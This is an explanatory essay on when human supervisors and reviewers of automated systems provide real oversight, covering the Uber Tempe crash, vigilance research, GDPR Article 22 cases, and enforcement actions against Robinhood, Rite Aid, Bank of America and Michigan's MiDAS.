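The law can reasonably demand attention only if people are able to give it. During the Second World War, the British air force noticed that radar operators missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter after that.

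Mackworth's volunteers had no task besides monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose work the NTSB cites, had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while a computer monitored the engine gauges. The computer sometimes missed faults, which participants had to catch. They caught about a third of these when the computer's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults the computer missed.

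Automation complacency is the decline in attention that comes from trusting a machine. These results suggest that it depends heavily on how an employer designs the job. Giving the supervisor another task makes it worse, and Uber did that when it removed the second operator. The experiments understate the problem in one respect, because the faults in them came every few minutes, while a test driver may go for weeks without having to prevent a crash.

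Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, prompting them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been reading. These times show how widely drivers differ, which matters to anyone deciding how much warning a car must give. They don't show how fast drivers can respond, because people react faster in an emergency.

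None of this fully excuses Vasquez. The volunteers in these studies tried to watch and failed, whereas she put her phone by the console and had the show streaming before she set off. The NTSB calls her distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency, and both descriptions may be true. Someone who has watched a car drive the same road safely 73 times has good reason to think that looking away is harmless. The research is stronger evidence against Uber, because the company could have read it before designing the job.

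### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident involving an automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even though that person had little control over how the system behaved. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the misleading panel.

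In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green also criticises the NTSB's findings on the Uber crash in Tempe. He credits the agency with recognising that anyone would lose vigilance on such a familiar route, but objects that it still named Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He also rejects the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind.

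Elish's pattern fits the Tempe prosecution well but fits regulation less well. Citigroup paid the fines over a trader's typing error, which the trader had found and cancelled. Regulators can punish a firm for weak controls without first deciding which employee was culpable, so they have less need to blame the nearest human.

The main objection to Elish is that a supervisor who cannot be blamed has less reason to watch. Carrier Management (2023) reports that lawyers and other experts saw Aziz Riad's prosecution as a warning to drivers who rely on automated systems. The objection also has some experimental support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes erred. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes caused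 by trusting the aid.

Those students knew that someone would check. Vasquez could have lost her job for using a phone, but only if somebody watched the video. A severe penalty that an operator doesn't expect to face probably does little to keep her attentive on an ordinary night. The operator should answer for a deliberate choice to look away, and the company should answer for making that choice easy and unlikely to be noticed, though Arizona's prosecutors pursued only the operator.

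### When the person in the seat is no longer the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way a car drives itself, but only if the government has authorised the car as self-driving. To be authorised, the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring the road so as to intervene immediately. The government must judge safety by a standard at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the car drives. The company and its managers can be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information.

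The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", with immunity for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while the automated feature is on. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters like insurance. If the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, the user has a set period to respond and loses the immunity when that period ends. The car must give enough time and must cope safely if nobody responds. The safety requirement matters because Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took about 26 seconds to take over.

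An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insurer can refuse to compensate the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car drive itself when doing so was inappropriate.

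The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or Aziz Riad, because both were supposed to monitor the road. The Act removes the driver's liability only where it also removes the duty to supervise. That avoids the worst version of Elish's problem, but leaves drivers using systems like Autopilot and operators of test cars under the ordinary law. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have had little chance to rule on these limits.

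### What an employer owes the person watching

No court has ruled on what supervision Uber owed Vasquez or the public. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family. The best guide to that duty of supervision is the list of changes the NTSB recorded when Uber resumed testing in December 2018.

| | Before the crash | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One, who watched the road and logged events | Two, with one only watching and driving |
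| Checks on attention | Video that supervisors rarely reviewed | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
| Time driving | Up to 10 hours, with breaks | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Phone ban | Part of a policy booklet | A separate policy that each operator signed |

Like Citigroup's new blocks, these changes prove little by themselves. But Uber had previously used two operators, already had the cameras, and had bought cars with emergency braking. The case against Uber is weaker on the braking than on the video, because solving the radar problem took engineering work.

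A second operator might have helped a lot. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away at once only about 12% of the time. In practice, they would influence each other. A colleague's presence would make it awkward to watch television, but it might also lead each operator to relax.

An employer that relies on a human supervisor should give that person a job people can do, with few competing tasks and shifts short enough for them to stay alert. It should check whether the supervisor is paying attention and should not make them the only protection against a failure it expects. Uber began letting any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern, so operators can report that the job is too hard before someone is hurt.

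Checking on an operator includes acting on the results soon enough to prevent harm. Uber's camera could have shown a supervisor that Vasquez was looking away while there was still time to retrain or replace her. Instead, investigators used its footage after the crash to help establish that she had not been watching the road.

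## When does a human reviewer count as real oversight?

The operator in Tempe had only seconds to correct the software. Someone who reviews a computer's recommendation to refuse a loan or dismiss a worker may have minutes or days, and can ask questions before anything happens. Data-protection law applies its special rules on automated decisions when the reviewer only clicks "approve", but not when the reviewer takes a real part in the decision.

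### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

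LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision was solely automated and can also be a legal duty in its own right. If a loan officer reads the file before the bank refuses the loan, Article 22 may not apply. If the officer reads it only after the applicant complains, the refusal was solely automated and the officer's review is one of the safeguards.

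A court has to ask whether software alone made the decision and, if the organisation says an employee was involved, whether that employee really took part. In 2023, two European courts each focused on one of these questions.

### SCHUFA and the borrowed decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

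In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. To show that the score affected people significantly, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

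The judges also wanted to prevent SCHUFA from escaping Article 22 by claiming that it had merely prepared the lender's decision. The lender could not explain the score, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, which the German court still had to decide.

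The SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If a lender weighed the same score against an applicant's salary and savings, the score might not count as a decision. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on how its clients use the score, which it may not know.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the court did not examine how carefully the banks' employees worked. They might have read every file closely and still refused nearly everyone with a low score, because low scores predict missed payments well. The judgment is good authority that a later human sign-off does not protect the company that produces the score, but it gives much less guidance on what a conscientious reviewer has to do.

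### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's decisions to block drivers were solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had blocked the drivers after its software detected possible fraud, and said that employees in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that this work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers the employees had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block.

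Uber lost because it could not prove what its employees had done. The judges did not have to find that the employees were incompetent or had read nothing. Case notes, records of conversations with drivers and a count of the alerts the employees had dismissed might have changed the result.

The drivers wanted information about the decisions, not their jobs back. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. It also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant explanations (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). That October, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply (Faragher, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*, 2023).

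On the same day as the Uber ruling, the appeal court decided a similar case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case lists what the drivers wanted to know about, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides. The court treated several such processes as automated decisions. Allocating a single ride affects a driver far less than a dismissal does, but thousands of these allocations determine the driver's earnings.

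### What the newer rules ask of a reviewer

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

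The Act also now lets organisations make most solely automated decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

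The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. An officer who could have intervened but never did would therefore count as human involvement, while a recruiter in the same position would probably fail the general test.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, gave more detail in a March 2026 draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the draft, the reviewer must be involved in every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because designers work long before anyone knows whom it will affect. The organisation should record what the reviewer did. The guidance was still a draft in the autumn, and the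 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the final version as forthcoming on 13 November.

The ICO also studied how employers use recruitment software, and found that most believed it only supported their decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which a manager sees every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated even though a person clicked the button, so two applicants for the same job can have different rights.

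In September 2025, California's privacy agency, the CPPA, finalised rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, which would have included many more systems. Under the final version, a decision with proper human involvement falls outside the rules, as the law firm Manatt explains in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

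These tests share five elements, though regulators have said much less about the last two. The European column below draws on the Uber ruling and earlier guidance that the ICO summarised in 2019.

| Element | European guidance and cases | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can go against the recommendation | Can alter the decision | Can make or change the decision |
| Information | Weighs up and interprets the recommendation | Considers the data and factors behind it | Analyses the output with other information |
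| Competence | Competent to disagree | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret the output |
| Time | No minimum | Acts before the decision applies, no minimum | No minimum |
| Disagreement | Does not follow the system "routinely" | Has an actual impact on outcomes, no set rate | No set rate |

The ICO came closest to a rule on disagreement in 2019, when it said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Routine agreement alone does not meet that test, which is sensible because a careful reviewer of a good system will agree with it nearly all the time. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, tells firms in its guidance to track how often reviewers reject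 the system's output, and why.

### Robinhood's approval bots

American brokers have to approve customers before letting them trade options, contracts that can lose money much faster than ordinary shares. Robinhood's written procedures gave this job to qualified supervisors, known as principals. In practice, software the firm called "option account approval bots" did it, with limited oversight from the principals. In a June 2021 settlement, FINRA found that the bots had approved thousands of customers who did not meet Robinhood's own criteria or whose accounts showed red flags.

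A later settlement, the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Tennessee Securities Division v. Robinhood Financial, LLC*, describes an approval process in which software decided almost instantly and no employee helped verify what applicants said about themselves. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Robinhood $70 Million FINRA Penalty* notes that rejected applicants could submit different answers and win approval, sometimes minutes later. A human reviewer who compared the two forms would have noticed the changed answers, but a simple automatic check would also have caught them.

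Faegre Drinker also reports that Robinhood did 20 reviews a week at one stage and 500 at another. In the six months to March 2020, Robinhood approved 10,772 options customers in Tennessee alone, or about 414 a week. Twenty reviews a week would have covered less than 5% of the approvals in that one state.

Robinhood's identity checks were worse because their software did find problems. It flagged applications as possible fraud, including some that used a dead person's Social Security number, and then overrode its own alerts. Between June 2016 and November 2018, the firm approved more than 90,000 flagged accounts without further manual review, roughly 700 a week. If each took ten minutes to check, three or four full-time employees could have reviewed them all, a small burden for a firm that opened 5.5 million accounts in that period.

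FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million, but the fine also covered misleading information, system failures and unreported complaints, so the total does not show how much was for the missing reviews. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order also does not show whether FINRA would have accepted such limited oversight if the software had made better decisions.

### The suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

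Robinhood had too few people checking. Two lawsuits against American health insurers allege that the reviewers were there but did not really review.

The first case followed a March 2023 ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's PxDx software compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the insurer accepts for it. Cigna's doctors then sign off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

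Cigna disputed the report and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures that patients have already had. It could also argue that doctors made the real decision when they drew up the list. Similarly, under the ICO's draft guidance, if a shop decides which payment cards it takes and a machine applies that rule, the human made the decision. But whether a test was medically necessary can depend on facts about the patient that a list does not include.

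The second suit, which families filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, UnitedHealth's software for estimating how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the insurer ended payments based on these estimates, overrode the patients' own doctors and disciplined employees who departed from them. If that is true, the employees lacked the authority in practice to overrule the software. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage.

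The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. But it says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, then, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Those appeals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 refusals, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to check the refusals that nobody challenged.

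Federal judges allowed parts of both cases to continue in early 2025. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed most claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but kept the contract claims. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In the Cigna case, the judge considered plans that similarly gave decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. Both judges had to assume the allegations were true, and neither ruled on whether the reviews were adequate.

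The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company's promises of human review matter. An insurer that tells its customers a doctor will decide has set a standard for itself, and a customer may be able to enforce that promise as a contract.

### Can reviewers catch the errors?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the rules legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge, and that they move the blame onto front-line staff, much as Elish describes. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that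 its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the system goes live.

Good experimental evidence supports the first step of his argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
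|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These people were trained, had the scan in front of them, and had full authority to disagree, so they would probably count as meaningful reviewers under the regulators' guidance. No patient's health depended on their answers, though, and they might have been more careful in a clinic.

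*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from staff who used a risk score to screen calls about suspected child abuse. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override one.

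One likely reason for the difference is that the call screeners had information beyond the score, including what the caller had told them, whereas the radiologists had only the scan. If so, reviewers are most useful when they can get information that the software lacks. Uber's team could have gotten it by talking to the drivers.

Green's critics can also say that review, besides catching errors, gives people a chance to explain themselves to someone who can act on what they say. Under Robodebt, an official who asked for payslips could have corrected a debt without understanding the software. And if agencies must prove that oversight works before they use an algorithm, some will keep an older manual process that makes more mistakes.

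Green's objection is hardest to answer where adding a reviewer removes other protections, as it does in the UK and California. A British employer whose human review is meaningful no longer owes rejected candidates the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO tries to prevent abuse by requiring reviewers to have real influence over every decision. But employers initially judge for themselves whether their reviewers are good enough, and the ICO found that most of the employers it studied had probably judged wrongly.

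### Reading a reviewer's numbers

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 200 applications a day, and one employee reviews them all. She works seven hours, or 420 minutes, so she has 2.1 minutes per application. Reading a file properly takes six minutes, so she can properly read at most 70 a day. She overturns two refusals a day, or 1%.

The time she spent per file is the stronger evidence against the lender. A court can infer from it that she can't have read most of the files, even without knowing how good the software is. The lender would need three reviewers to do the work properly. The lender could reply that many files are simple, which a court could check against a log of the time she spent on each one. An average of 2.1 minutes per file could mean that she read the difficult files carefully and dealt with the easy ones quickly, or that she read the first 70 and clicked through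 the rest.

The 1% is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the software is wrong. Assume that both of the refusals she overturns each day really were mistakes:

| Wrong refusals in the 200 | She corrects | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% |

The lender can find out which row of the table describes it by having a second employee decide a random sample of the applications without seeing the software's recommendation. If it never did this, a court could reasonably doubt its claim that the review worked.

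An override rate of zero is more revealing. Suppose 3% of the software's refusals are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of the errors. She should then overturn about 15 refusals in every 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that she overturns none of 1,000 is less than one in a million. Either the software is much more accurate than that or she isn't reviewing, and the lender should have to show which.

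Regulators could require a minimum override rate, but that would be easy to game. If the lender told its reviewer to overturn 5% of refusals, she could pick ten of each day's 200 at random. If ten of the 200 were wrong, she would correct one every two days on average. The other nineteen loans she approved in that time would go to people the lender was right to refuse.

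## What checking for errors did the law require of automated decisions?

A lender can learn how often its whole decision process goes wrong, which no single file reveals, by having a second employee decide a random sample of applications again. Regulators and courts have faulted organisations for never measuring their error rates, in some cases even though a person looked at each alert before anyone acted on it.

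### Rite Aid's face-recognition alerts

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Employees added pictures of suspects to a database, and cameras scanned everyone who came in. If the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most of the pictures came with an instruction to ask the person to leave and to call the police if they refused.

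The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a US ban on unfair business practices, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company had never tested the software's accuracy or asked its two suppliers for test results. One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few shops but didn't work out how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

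Rite Aid's policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they didn't do so for about two thirds of alerts. They still recorded thousands of false matches. The FTC found more by looking at where the alerts came from. Over 5,000 came from shops more than 100 miles from the one that had added the picture. One picture, added in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of that picture's alerts, and every one was "bad match". Rite Aid left the picture in the database. An automatic rule that suspended any picture that produced most of its alerts on the other side of the country would have suspended this one.

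The employees were free to reject a match, but they lacked the information and competence that regulators expect of a genuine reviewer. The alerts generally left out the software's confidence score. Training was supposed to last an hour or two, and it never covered how to compare two faces. When the instruction in an alert was only to observe someone or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. In one shop, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

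A business practice is unfair under US law if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC therefore did not have to prove an error rate, which would have been hard because Rite Aid had kept so few records. The FTC faulted the company partly for not knowing how often its system was wrong. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether a shop must take all the precautions the FTC listed.

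The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, according to the FTC's announcement. To use another biometric security system, such as voice recognition, it would need a programme for testing the system and controlling its risks, and would have to stop using the system if it could not control those risks. It would also have to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them, investigate their complaints, and answer in writing. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that Rite Aid was not fined. The company was already bankrupt, and it closed its last shops in October 2025.

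### How an accurate system can make mostly wrong accusations

Suppose 100,000 people visit a chain's shops in a week, and 100 of them are in its database. The software recognises 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In the database | Not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The software is right about 99,000 of the 100,000 visitors, so its supplier can truthfully call it 99% accurate. But 999 of its 1,098 alerts are wrong, so 91% of the people it flags are innocent. Innocent visitors outnumber suspects by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are suspects.

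In general, if *p* is the share of people who are really suspects, *s* the share of suspects the software recognises and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then

share of alerts that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Cutting the false-positive rate, *f*, from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about half the alerts wrong. If 5% of visitors were suspects, 84% of the original software's alerts would be right. A supplier's test on a group with many suspects can therefore make a system look much more reliable than it will be in a shop.

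Adding pictures to a face recognition database raises the chance of a false alert. If the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a visitor who isn't in the database has about a 1% chance of setting off an alert when it holds 10,000 pictures. With 20,000 pictures, the chance is about 2%. Rite Aid had at least tens of thousands of people in its database and told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

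Having an employee check each alert helps, but perhaps not enough. If employees at the imaginary chain rejected three quarters of the false matches and none of the real ones, they would still accuse about 250 innocent people along with the 99 suspects, so 72% of the accusations would be wrong. The chain would discover this only if it recorded what happened after each alert.

### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

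South Wales Police began a face-recognition pilot in 2017, scanning crowds for people on a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged it and won on appeal in August 2020. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Police use of facial recognition technology infringes European Convention on Human Rights*, the court found that the legal framework left officers too much discretion, that the force's data-protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased.

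The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that this duty required the police to find out whether their software was biased, and that they had never tried, either by testing it themselves or through independent checks. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The lower court had sided with the police because it saw no specific reason to assume that the software worked less well for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty.

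The police also relied on the officers who checked each match before anyone was stopped. The judges rejected this because the duty concerns the process a public body follows, and because people make mistakes too, especially in identifying faces. A hypothetical example supports their conclusion. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 white passers-by and five in 1,000 Black ones, and officers catch 80% of the mistakes in both groups. They would wrongly stop one in 5,000 white people and one in 1,000 Black people. The checks make wrongful stops much rarer, but a Black passer-by is still five times as likely to be wrongly stopped, and nobody has learned that the software is biased.

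The alerts alone would not have revealed the bias. To compare error rates, the police needed to know how many people from each group had walked past the cameras, but the system deleted the scans of people it did not match almost immediately. Because this deletion protects privacy, a force has to test the software separately, for example on volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory later did this for South Wales and London police. Its 2023 report found more false matches for Black people at low match thresholds, but no statistically significant difference at a higher one. A police force can use such a test to choose a setting, as well as to decide whether to use the software at all.

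Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat the case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing. Bridges had no access to the software, so the only way to get it tested was to put that burden on the police.

### Untested lending models

The equality duty does not bind private companies, but consumer-protection and fair-lending law can impose a similar requirement on lenders. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, one of which was that it had failed to test its underwriting models for unfair results.

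One of Earnest's models used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. This rate may help predict whether applicants will repay, but it also penalizes them for what others from their college did. The attorney general alleged that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The settlement requires written policies on the use of AI and regular fair-lending tests.

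In *Bridges*, the police breached the equality duty simply by not checking for bias. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged both that the lender had failed to test its model and that the model had disadvantaged particular groups, so the settlement is weaker evidence that a private lender breaks the law by leaving a harmless model untested.

### The investigation Bank of America replaced

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid cards. If a cardholder reported money stolen from the card, federal law required the bank to investigate in good faith and to have a reasonable basis before refusing the claim. Until late September 2020, the bank's staff could compare the place of the withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, watch footage from the cash machine if the bank owned it, or contact the customer.

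Fraud claims surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank began running them through an automated filter. If a claim met any one of the filter's three indicators, the bank refused it without further investigation and, for most of the period, froze the account. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, covers about 188,000 claims from customers whom the bank wrongly refused in this way. The order has no count of correct refusals, so it does not give the filter's error rate.

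The bank knew that the filter could not replace an investigation. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that finding fraud would require detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The 188,000 claims arrived over about 36 weeks, or some 5,200 a week. If each needed half an hour, 65 full-time employees could have reviewed them. Reviewing the correct refusals too might have tripled that number, and the bank could not have trained so many people immediately. But it had $2.5 trillion in assets and used the filter for more than eight months, so it probably had the money and time to hire and train them.

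The bank also applied the filter to older claims in California that its staff had already investigated and paid. The filter rejected more than 11,000 of them, and the bank assumed the filter was right and took the money back. It could have tested the filter by pulling a hundred of these files, which would have shown whether the investigators or the filter was usually right.

Until March 2021, the bank generally told Californians with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency. In August 2020, that agency was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. Some customers went months without benefits, and some lost their homes or cars.

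The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $100 million to the CFPB, and the banking regulator OCC (2022) announced a further $125 million penalty. The bank also had to compensate the customers, including for losses they suffered while they could not use their money. The CFPB barred the bank from refusing a claim or freezing an account "solely" because of the filter, so the bank can still use a filter to decide which claims to examine first.

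### MiDAS and the people it accused

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let its software, MiDAS, find people guilty of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' records, going back up to six years. Like Robodebt, it averaged people's wages, but over each quarter.

The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes the next step as the claimants alleged it. MiDAS sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with "I needed the money" as one of the possible answers. The questionnaire did not explain what had aroused suspicion, and it went to an online account that many people had stopped using. MiDAS automatically determined that anyone who did not answer within ten days, or who chose certain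 answers, had committed fraud. Those people had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount.

#### How often MiDAS was wrong

In August 2017 the state finished reviewing the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
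|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The 93% error rate given in many accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, which the agency reviewed itself, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The Sixth Circuit attributed the 93% figure to the state's auditor, but the court was relying on the claimants' complaint.

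In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so neither figure is a count of people who were owed their benefits. MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than intent to cheat, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove.

Investigators' cases were reversed about half as often as the computer's, though they may have been different kinds of cases. A 44% error rate is still terrible for an accusation of fraud. Partway through the review of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. Averaging can produce a wrong weekly figure, and an investigator who starts from that figure can read the file carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

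#### Who had to answer for it

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard beforehand. Patti Cahoo and others sued agency officials on this ground. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. They argued that no earlier case concerned software like MiDAS, and that the software, not they, had caused the harm. In 2019 the court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that states could avoid the Constitution by adopting new technology if that were an excuse, and that the officials had run MiDAS and enforced its findings.

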